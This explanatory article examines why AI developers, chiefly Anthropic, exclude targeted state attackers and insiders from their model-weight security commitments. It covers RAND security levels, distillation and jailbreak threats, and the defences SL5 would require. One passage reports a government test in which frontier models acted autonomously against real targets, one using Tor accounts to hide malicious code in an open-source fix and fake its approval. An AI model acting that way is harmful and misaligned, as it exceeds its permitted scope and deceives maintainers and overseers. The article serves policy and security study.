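# Why AI developers say defending against state attackers is beyond their responsibility

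## Which attackers do developers leave out, and what reasons do they give?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training produces a model's weights, which are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in a file, which is several terabytes for the largest models, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer.

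Some developers have published what they will do to defend against attackers. Anthropic, which has explained its position at most length, promises strong protection against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It does not promise this against the most capable state attackers, meaning a government's intelligence or military hackers, or a group working with a government's resources, once they have targeted the company. Whether this exclusion is reasonable depends on the reasons for it, and Anthropic's reasons have changed.

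The file is worth stealing partly because training a top model takes huge computing infrastructure, specialised staff and billions of dollars, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* explains. A thief gets much of the result without paying for it. A thief also escapes the developer's oversight, because the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts only when people use the model through the developer. A stolen copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but they may not last. In its policy on catastrophic risk, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic assumes that anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) can probably remove them without much trouble.

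### The RAND levels

Most discussion of who can steal what uses a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs, such as hobbyists trying well-known tricks.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort, or who attack many targets at once and take what they can get.
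- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state services.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same services, a level that RAND considered not currently possible.

State attacks can fall almost anywhere on this scale. If an intelligence service sends the same fraudulent email to ten thousand companies, that is not an SL5 attack, and a company with decent defences should withstand it. The dispute is about SL4 and SL5, where the service chooses a specific target and designs the operation around it.

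In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Free Press Journal, 2026). So the gap may begin a little lower than the one their critics usually argue about.

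### Anthropic's list

Anthropic's own scale, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), is easy to confuse with RAND's. It requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The ASL-2 Security Standard should stop most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 Security Standard, in force since May 2025, is meant to protect against sophisticated attackers without state backing.

The 2025 policy covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees (with an exception explained below), and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes attacks by state-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically, for instance through a novel attack chain or by recruiting an employee. A novel attack chain is a sequence of intrusion steps built for one victim, often using "zero-day" flaws,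 which the software's maker does not yet know about. The policy also excludes attacks by about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build such chains themselves.

So the policy does not exclude states as such. It excludes a way of attacking, one that mostly states can afford.

In the same passage, Anthropic said it left these attackers out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". It did not cite difficulty or cost. ASL-3 becomes necessary when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A government with its own weapons laboratories does not need that kind of help. If the danger is that the model raises novices to a level that states passed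 long ago, then the thieves to worry about are novices and people who would give them the model, and a security standard that stops those thieves prevents most of the harm.

In 2025, Anthropic's written position was that defending against states would become its responsibility once its models offered them something valuable. It set a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state, and expected that threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, it required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which it described as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries". It also called the safeguards in its policy "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would contain.

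### The insiders

The exception for employees dates from 14 May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into force. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people whom a foreign service had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excludes sophisticated insiders whether or not a state is behind them. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

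Leaving out sophisticated insiders is a bigger exclusion than it sounds, because Anthropic's footnote defines them by access alone. In ordinary security talk, a sophisticated insider has both authorised access and the technical ability to abuse it. Under Anthropic's definition, the term covers any insider who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, whatever their skill. All other insiders count as basic, even brilliant engineers. The standard therefore covers employees who would have to break into those systems, but not those who already have access or can request it.

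The reason for leaving out states does not apply to insiders. An employee who copies the weights for money can sell them to a criminal group, and one with a grievance can publish them, which gives the model to the novices ASL-3 is meant to keep away from it. In the footnote, Anthropic gave no separate reason for leaving insiders out and said only that it would keep strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher levels.

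The amendment also lowers ASL-3 relative to RAND's scale. After May 2025, ASL-3 includes only some of the insiders that SL3 includes, so a company could meet ASL-3 as written and still fall short of SL3. That would fit the assessments the Financial Times reported, though the coverage doesn't connect the two.

A second argument concerned people who do not work for Anthropic. Anthropic serves its models partly through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights pass through machines that other companies own and maintain, and Google is a direct competitor. An outside critic argued that some people at these companies could reach the weights, that Anthropic's standard clearly covered corporate espionage, and that Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting it. According to the critic, Anthropic replied that the May amendment had dealt with the problem. That is true only if staff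 at a cloud provider are "insiders", and the critic objected that everyone he had spoken to took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic.

An Anthropic employee, giving his own impression rather than an official ruling, interpreted the scope differently. He said it includes people at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic is well protected against them. He added that theft by somebody out of scope would still be a security incident. Others in the discussion defended the company by arguing that cloud customers have long relied on technical and contractual controls to manage this risk, and that the critic had not shown those controls were too weak.

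The text of the policy does not settle the question. The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights. A technician who services the servers arguably has such access, which would put him out of scope and contradict the employee's reading. But the ASL-3 standard also requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the security criteria in a partner's environment, which would be an odd requirement if the partner's staff were exempt. The uncertainty matters because a state service could plausibly reach the weights through the cloud companies, and a reader of the policy cannot tell how far Anthropic has promised to defend against that.

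### A different reason in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and began to publish Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. In the February report, Anthropic still excluded state programs that target it, the ten or so groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. But in the appendix on weight security it gave a different reason, that defending against such actors "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

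The reason here is that the defence does not exist yet, no longer that the theft would do little harm. The report does not specify whether the obstacle is money, time or the state of the art. Both reasons can be true, since a company can lack a defence it does not need. But if states gain nothing from the weights, there is nothing to fix, whereas if the defence is merely missing, a reader will want to know what it would take and when it will come. The report refers such questions to a separate roadmap.

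The same appendix lists ten security controls, and several would also hinder the state attackers that Anthropic puts out of scope. Egress bandwidth limits cap how fast data can leave a sensitive environment, so copying a file of several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the model weights. Only software on an approved list can run on employees' devices. If an attacker steals valid credentials and uses them from outside approved network locations, the system refuses operations on sensitive resources. Anthropic declines to claim that all these controls would hold against an attacker who designs an operation to get around them.

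Anthropic's second Risk Report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The most detailed account of the report's security appendix is a blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the post, Anthropic again places sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the bar for stopping them. Free Press Journal reports the same admission, and also reports that Anthropic says it is investing in stronger safeguards.

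The two accounts agree, which is decent evidence for the substance of what was said, though not for the exact wording. The comparison with other companies deserves more caution, because Anthropic knows its own defences in detail and can hardly know its competitors' as well. The reported assessments support the comparison for OpenAI but do not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Saying that nobody meets a standard can also either warn the public or excuse the company that says it, depending on what the company does next.

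Anthropic apparently expects the problem to grow. ai.rud.is lists three trends from the appendix. First, new computing capacity keeps coming from providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more possible targets. Second, models improve faster than defences do. Third, the incentive to steal the weights rises as Anthropic closes easier ways of getting at its models' abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly or making it harder to train a rival model on its models' outputs. Success in that part of its security program therefore raises the pressure on the part that Anthropic says is not ready.

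The August report lists the ten controls again and adds caveats to six of them. Anthropic blacked out the caveats and did not say which six controls they apply to. The security reason for this is obvious, but it means outsiders can't judge how far each control falls short.

### What the other developers say

In Newsit's paraphrase, OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report by calling the security of its models a core priority and saying that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. In that paraphrase, OpenAI doesn't say whether it leaves out state attackers or give a reason for doing so.

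The remaining three companies' statements date from 2025 and may be out of date. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind tied its recommended protections to RAND's levels and argued that strong security at one company does society little good unless the other developers match it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, limits the protection of its most dangerous models to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI aims to prevent motivated non-state attackers from stealing its models, but it doesn't explain why it leaves out state attackers. None of the three gives an argument as developed as Anthropic's, and we can't assume they share Anthropic's reasons.

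In these statements, none of the companies says that defence against states is somebody else's responsibility. Anthropic's term, "out of scope", describes the limits of a promise and doesn't assign the task to anyone. When Anthropic mentions governments, it asks to work with them. Its reply in December 2026, in Free Press Journal's words, stressed "the need for continued cooperation between governments and technology companies". Saying that a company shouldn't do the job alone is a weaker claim than saying the job isn't the company's, and is easier to defend.

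### Five claims

Developers and their defenders tend to give several reasons at once. In World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, for example, unnamed security experts attribute the weak defences in a single sentence to financial cost, the wish to stay competitive and too little government involvement. These reasons should be assessed separately, because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

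1. *We need not.* A state gains too little from the stolen model for the theft to matter. This was Anthropic's reason in 2025. It is a claim about what a particular model can do, so every new model puts it to the test again.

2. *We cannot.* No company can stop a top intelligence service by itself. The August report comes closest to this, but what Anthropic reportedly wrote there is that no developer does meet the bar. That none could is a further step.

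3. *It costs too much*, in money and in research speed. Rosen, now head of research at a think tank on AI policy, says that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting what employees can reach, and that such steps slow down the work of improving models. She is a critic of the companies' security, which makes her a more credible witness to the cost than a company would be. Anthropic's talk of "investments" points the same way without naming a sum.

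4. *We would fall behind.* A unilateral commitment, one that a company keeps whatever its competitors do, may hand the lead to a less careful rival. This differs from the complaint about cost, because a burden that every developer carried equally would still be expensive but would put nobody at a disadvantage. Anthropic's policy has moved towards this way of thinking since the February 2026 rewrite, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

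5. *It is the government's job.* Companies do not defend themselves against foreign armies, the argument goes, and should not have to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. The developers' own statements support only a milder version. Anthropic treats the protection of the strongest models as a matter of national security that calls for public and private cooperation, in Newsit's paraphrase, and in the same reply it accepts that it needs to invest more itself. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that the government does have a job here, but a different one: the labs, she told the Financial Times, "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

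## Does a state gain enough from a stolen model for the theft to matter?

If a developer doesn't need to stop state attackers, it doesn't have to explain why it can't or what stopping them would cost. The argument that it doesn't need to is better than it may look, and Anthropic set out most of it in 2024.

### The added-harm argument

The argument starts from the idea that safeguards should get stricter as the possible harm grows. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this the "principle of proportional protection" and bases the company's policy on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds the practical reason that a company should concentrate its strictest safeguards on the models that pose the greatest risk and leave itself more freedom with the rest.

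The sensible measure of harm from a theft is how much more the thief can do with the model than without it. Anthropic measures weapons risk this way, comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to a model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start.

A major state already employs weapons experts, so a model that mainly helps novices would add little to the state's capabilities. If such a state stole the model, the theft would therefore cause little extra harm, even if it were easy, and the effort spent preventing it would do more good elsewhere.

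This reasoning is sound for a model whose main danger is that it helps novices. Whether a given model fits that description is an empirical question, and Anthropic treated it as one. The exclusion depends on a condition Anthropic attached in October 2024, which was a prediction that further testing "should confirm" how little states would gain.

The novice test can't show whether a state would gain much from a stolen model, since it assumes an attacker without expertise. The policy included a second check, in which Anthropic would assess whether any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards was already close to needing ASL-4. But in October 2024 Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 thresholds, so it excluded states before defining how much help to them would be too much.

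Anthropic partly filled this gap in March 2025, when it added the threshold for models that substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. To meet the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model would have to lift a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This tests how far a weaker program could catch up, but not what the strongest states would gain, because their programs are the standard of comparison.

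### Who else ends up with the copy, and what else it can do

The calculation so far covers only what the first thief does with the model. A critic who responded to the May 2025 amendment pointed out that attackers may steal a model because it is valuable rather than for weapons, and that copies may then spread. If copies spread, the novices ASL-3 is meant to stop will have the model too. The danger could also grow after the theft as people find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

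Anthropic had addressed a version of this in the changelog to the amendment. It argued that novices could cause harm on the scale it feared only if many people had access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to give them that access. This is plausible. A state also has reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, because a leak would expose the operation and give the model to its rivals.

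Still, Anthropic's policy requires it to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, whereas nobody can recall a stolen model. Theft could therefore be rarer than jailbreaking and still do much of the harm. The critic, though, worried much less about chemical and biological weapons than about models that speed up AI research. He thought one could defend ASL-3 security as adequate for the weapons threshold.

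The main premise of the added-harm argument doesn't hold for AI research. The argument treats a model as a substitute for expertise, so whoever has the most experts gains the least. But a model that does useful AI research is closer to a multiplier of expertise. It works quickly and cheaply and outperforms people at some narrow tasks, and a state with good AI researchers is better placed to use it than a state without them.

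Anthropic conceded much of this from the start. Its 2024 policy had a single threshold for research, which a model would cross by either fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic expected a model past that threshold to need protection from state-level attackers, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. It kept the requirement of state-level protection for dramatic acceleration, but required only ASL-3 security for automating an entry-level researcher. According to the May changelog, theft wasn't a concern at the lower level because the danger there was mainly that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing them. The critic replied that such a model would also be dangerous in the hands of a hostile or less careful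 developer.

A model crosses the higher threshold if it brings about two average years of AI progress in one. Anthropic estimates that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training a factor of 3. Together, these give about 35-fold growth a year in what Anthropic calls effective compute, so two years of growth in one is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 policy, notes that this requires more than a doubling of research progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, everything else has to improve about 2.7 times as fast.

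One security standard has to cover every model between two thresholds. The argument about novices applies to the weakest models that need ASL-3. A model just short of doubling the pace of AI progress would also need only ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by the states with the most to gain from stealing it. Measurement takes time, so a developer may not learn that a model has crossed the upper threshold until it has been in use for a while. This is the hardest of the critic's objections to answer, because it does not depend on guessing whom a thief would share the model with.

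### Could a state get the same thing without stealing it?

Some people accept that a top model would be valuable to a state but doubt that it is worth protecting at great expense. They argue that a state has cheaper ways to get something similar.

One of these is distillation, in which the attacker puts many questions to the model through its public service, records the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. According to ai.rud.is's description of the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model really improves on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic has tried to make this harder by showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning and by having a smaller model shorten and rewrite much of what the main model writes between tool calls.

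To test these defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced the benefit to an imitator in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. At the time of the report, they covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against someone determined to get around them. So distillation works well enough to worry the company. It has also accused Chinese AI labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

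In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that being able to imitate a model makes its weights unimportant. He wrote the essay in early 2025, when many people believed that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 model for a few million dollars. He argues that the true cost was much higher and that OpenAI's newer, more expensive models would pull further ahead. He had not seen conclusive evidence that DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from o1, but even if it did, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects that an attacker will still want the original in some cases, such as when the quality of the underlying base model matters a lot.

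That single comparison, from an early stage of the technique, shows that the copy was worse, but not that the difference would justify a major intelligence operation. Brundage's remark about price is more persuasive. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they didn't already. A model may be worth more or less to a thief than it cost to train, but governments that will pay a billion dollars for one act of sabotage can afford a serious attempt at theft.

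Distillation requires access to a model's answers, and developers now have strong models that they don't sell. Anthropic has one called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its top Mythos models and which it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can't distill a model like this, so the possibility of distillation is no reason to worry less about theft of its weights.

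A state could also wait for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, to catch up. If that takes only months, stealing a model gains the state only those months. One commentator, writing on ai.rud.is, thinks the open model GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Claude Mythos 5, but he marks this as his own opinion and cites no test results. His view is also hard to reconcile with the accusations against the Chinese labs, which would have little reason to copy a model they could already match.

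Anthropic has reasoned in a similar way. A footnote dating from its 2024 policy says that it may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk. But in that case it must also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

The value of a few months' lead depends on how the thief uses the model. A ministry that wants help with paperwork can wait for open-weight models to catch up. An intelligence service looking for software flaws benefits most from those that nobody else has found and repaired, and an AI program can use the head start to build its next model. Brundage doesn't discuss the open-weight lag specifically, but his reply about imitation also applies to it. He argues that frontier models keep improving while imitators catch up, so some weights will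 always be worth protecting.

### What the 2026 models change

Hacking is a hard case for the argument that states have little to gain from a stolen model. In 2024 Anthropic listed cyber operations, including the discovery of novel zero-day exploit chains, as an ability that needed watching, but set no threshold for it. The August 2026 report still did not include offensive hacking among its formal threat models, although ai.rud.is considers hacking the largest single cause of the report's changes. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. Without a threshold, Anthropic's policy doesn't automatically require stronger security, however much a stolen model would improve a state's hacking.

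Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from its own evaluations that the model was a meaningful leap in offensive capability. It limited Mythos 5 to invited users and offered the public Fable 5. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights would not get the classifiers and would in effect have Mythos 5, so the public version is a poor guide to what a thief would get.

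In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, frontier models running without their normal safeguards acted on their own against real targets. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and gave them access to the internet. Models took 19 such actions across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the model tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor, hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

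It had also picked the wrong target. A competent state hacker could do everything in that sequence, and the test did not compare the model with an intelligence service. Such a model would give a state more labour. Skilled hackers are scarce even in large services, and a service that had the weights could run as many copies as its computers allowed, with no developer watching.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) plays down the popular fear of AI producing exploits at scale and puts more weight on attackers who work faster, across more targets, with fewer resources. According to The Next Web, the misuse cases have links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and include state surveillance and work on conventional weapons. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models could do in the wrong hands, says such work has usually required experienced analysts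 or highly trained engineers. It finds that models are steadily improving at simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, and that the people misusing them already benefit.

A link to a country doesn't prove that its government was involved, and users' impressions of a benefit are not measurements of it. But the report covers customers whom Anthropic could detect and cut off, which it couldn't do to a state running its own copy of the model.

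For AI research, the tests meant to confirm the 2024 prediction are becoming less informative. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, models scored too high on its best task-based tests for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

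thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so small differences probably mean little. Model 2's lead is larger, and it is notable because the model is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, about a month of ordinary progress. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because of what the model was for. If he is right, Model 2, which outsiders can't distil, is unusually good at what a rival AI program would most want from it.

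Anthropic no longer claims that states gain little from models at the highest capability levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once a model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, robotics and AI. A developer should then be able to argue strongly that theft would not make anyone, including teams "backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy recommends about the same security for models that significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create new chemical or biological weapons. These recommendations are for the whole industry, but Anthropic also set out its own plans. For the chemical and biological weapons threshold, it planned to keep protections at least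 as strong as ASL-3. For the research threshold, it planned to fund ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

It later redefined both thresholds, for weapons in May 2026 and for research in July, each time to "better track the threat model of concern". thezvi finds the new wording on research harder to follow but acceptable. On biological weapons, he notes that the threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is reasonable as the main scenario but too narrow as the only one. Expertise is also what a major state is least likely to lack, so a threshold based on it will tend to miss other ways such a state would gain from a model. More generally, thezvi argues that a developer should need much better reasons than it now does to change its rules when a model is about to trigger them.

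The 2024 rationale therefore still holds for the danger it was written about, since a major state probably gains little from a model that can coach novices in making known weapons. It no longer justifies leaving states out altogether, because a state can use the same weights for hacking and AI research, and Anthropic can't currently show that the gain there is small.

### Has anyone stolen the weights?

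The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts backed by many governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed a breach that gave outsiders access to models. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April and obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed any weights.

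The lack of known cases is weak evidence that states don't want the weights very much, because outsiders would probably see no sign of a successful theft. A state that ran a stolen model on its own machines would send no traffic to the developer and would have good reason to keep quiet. The victim might not know, or might prefer not to tell; Brundage points out that a company can suffer a breach without the public finding out. A stolen frontier model that anybody could download would be much harder to hide, so the lack of known cases is better evidence that thieves have not been publishing such models than that no state has one.

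## Can a company stop a top intelligence service on its own?

A developer can concede that a state would gain a lot from its weights and still argue that it can't prevent the theft. The best support for this argument comes from RAND's 2024 report, which introduced the security levels SL1 to SL5. RAND (2024) concluded that reaching SL5 is "currently not possible" and that putting in place all the measures it requires will likely take help from the national security community.

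That conclusion covers only the handful of top-priority operations that the most capable services carry out, and an SL5 system would only have to stop most of them. RAND believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so somebody would first have to develop several of the measures. But it left out solutions that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the remaining work is a large engineering job, parts of which could take years. RAND claimed that nobody could reach SL5 in mid-2024, and that a company probably can't reach it without a government's help.

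Not all of the experts RAND consulted agreed with its statement about SL5. It interviewed about thirty people from government, AI companies and the security industry, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's statement is a considered judgement somewhere between these extremes.

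### The attacker

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. SL5 is meant to stop an operation that they assume is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They assume these attackers can also use infrastructure and access that their government has built up over decades.

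The budget is about what Stuxnet reportedly cost, but it understates what the attacker can do because, as RAND points out, states develop tools once and use them many times. For instance, a flaw giving remote control of the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A service that already has one pays almost nothing to use it again, although each use risks revealing the flaw to the victim.

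The attacker also has many ways in. RAND lists 38, in nine categories that include software flaws, stolen passwords, wiretaps, tampered hardware and bribery. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company has to cover all the categories, because extra spending on software security won't stop an employee from taking a bribe. It also can't judge the danger from publicly known attacks alone. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

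RAND's list of attack methods even includes armed break-ins and military takeover. No company can hold off an army, but a service that wants to copy a model secretly has good reason to avoid using force. It is harder to say how much a company can do against the quieter methods.

### What only a government can supply

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that SL5 depends on powers that private companies don't have. Several of the authors work at Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and governments, and they disclose that the company could profit if people follow their recommendations. Their case for government involvement rests mainly on five things:

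- Classified threat intelligence: spy agencies can learn which foreign groups are targeting AI labs and how. A company sees attacks on its own systems and whatever others choose to share. Government hackers can also test a lab's defences with techniques that private testers don't have.
- Personnel vetting: an ordinary commercial check covers criminal records and past employment. A government clearance also looks at a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and lying on the forms can have legal consequences.
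- Secured sites: a government can designate and run places that have the protections it uses for classified work.
- Counterintelligence: this means finding and countering a foreign service's attempts to place or recruit people inside the company.
- Deterrence: a government can threaten another state with sanctions or diplomatic consequences for stealing weights. It can also usually work out who was behind a major attack, although proving it in public is harder.

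Counterintelligence and deterrence belong on this list. A company can watch its own staff, but it can't follow a foreign intelligence officer around San Francisco or impose sanctions on a country.

It is less clear whether companies can build secured sites on their own. Gekker and colleagues say that companies can't achieve the necessary physical isolation independently. Thiergart and colleagues, however, want companies to build such sites themselves, following the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secret material. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio emissions, and pairs of interlocking doors that control how staff pass through. The company's own chief security officer would certify the result. Whether that gives as much assurance as government accreditation is one of the draft's open questions, so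 a company that builds its own site may still need a government to judge whether it is secure enough.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of government vetting, with five levels. It starts with a disclosure form modelled on the government's and adds interviews with the candidate and their references for the most sensitive jobs. They call it the strongest approximation the private sector can manage, and say companies may still need government help. But Brundage thinks requiring government clearances for everybody at the frontier companies isn't viable, because so many of the people they depend on aren't US citizens. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the strictest vetting to the small group with access to the weights.

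Some equipment is also easier to get with a government's cooperation. Government contractors can use network encryption devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies to a higher standard than the one in the draft. They may also be able to buy chips through a trusted-supplier programme closed to other private companies. A developer could get access to both by becoming a contractor, without handing over its whole defence to the government.

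Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 needs at least five years, with active support from the national security community. Counting from early 2026, that means 2031 at the earliest. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Since the Task Force's date is a goal rather than an estimate, 2031 is probably the better guide.

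Relying on government help also means assuming that the attacker is foreign. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries where the intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A company there can't reasonably ask those same services to vet its staff.

### What a company can do itself

A company can take several of the most useful measures without special powers. It can start by cutting the number of people who can reach the weights, which requires no new technology. RAND considers this critical at SL3, below the levels aimed at leading state services. It is practical because, as Brundage points out, almost all uses of a model, including most research, don't require direct access to the weights. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the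 low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Requiring several approvals is also a mature safeguard. Under the system described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights identifies themselves with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither can act alone. Approvals make a single stolen account much less useful, but they do less against two colluding employees or an attacker who bypasses the approval system.

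A hardened interface is a program that lets authorised staff query a model or train it further, but makes it hard to copy the weights. RAND recommends that any code with access to the weights be simple and use as little outside software as possible, because every extra feature gives an attacker something else to exploit.

Companies can build software versions of this now, but at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software alone for the most critical points and asks for specialised hardware. For SL5 it recommended developing a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still listed a secure module for weights among the things somebody should design and build, so the form of this measure that would best resist a state is not mature.

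Confidential computing, which is less mature, uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use and lets only approved code work with it. A company can easily keep a model encrypted on a disk, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt the model to run it, and an attacker who controls the server can then read it from memory. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

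By March 2026 some commercial AI chips had such features, but Thiergart and colleagues found that these fell short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory protection and code checks depend partly on the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't enforce them alone. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises. Current designs have no defence against an attacker who leaks data by combining approved operations that are each harmless on their own.

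A developer can't fix these problems by itself, because chip makers have to design the protections in before manufacturing, and that takes years. Here it needs better suppliers more than it needs a government. It can ask for the protections early and make them a condition of its purchases.

According to Daily Sabah, the NSA said in early December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other US officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If the threat proves serious, it could weaken confidential computing, encrypted links between sites, and the digital signatures that show which code a company has approved, but a physical limit on how fast data can leave a building would still work.

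### How much an egress limit helps

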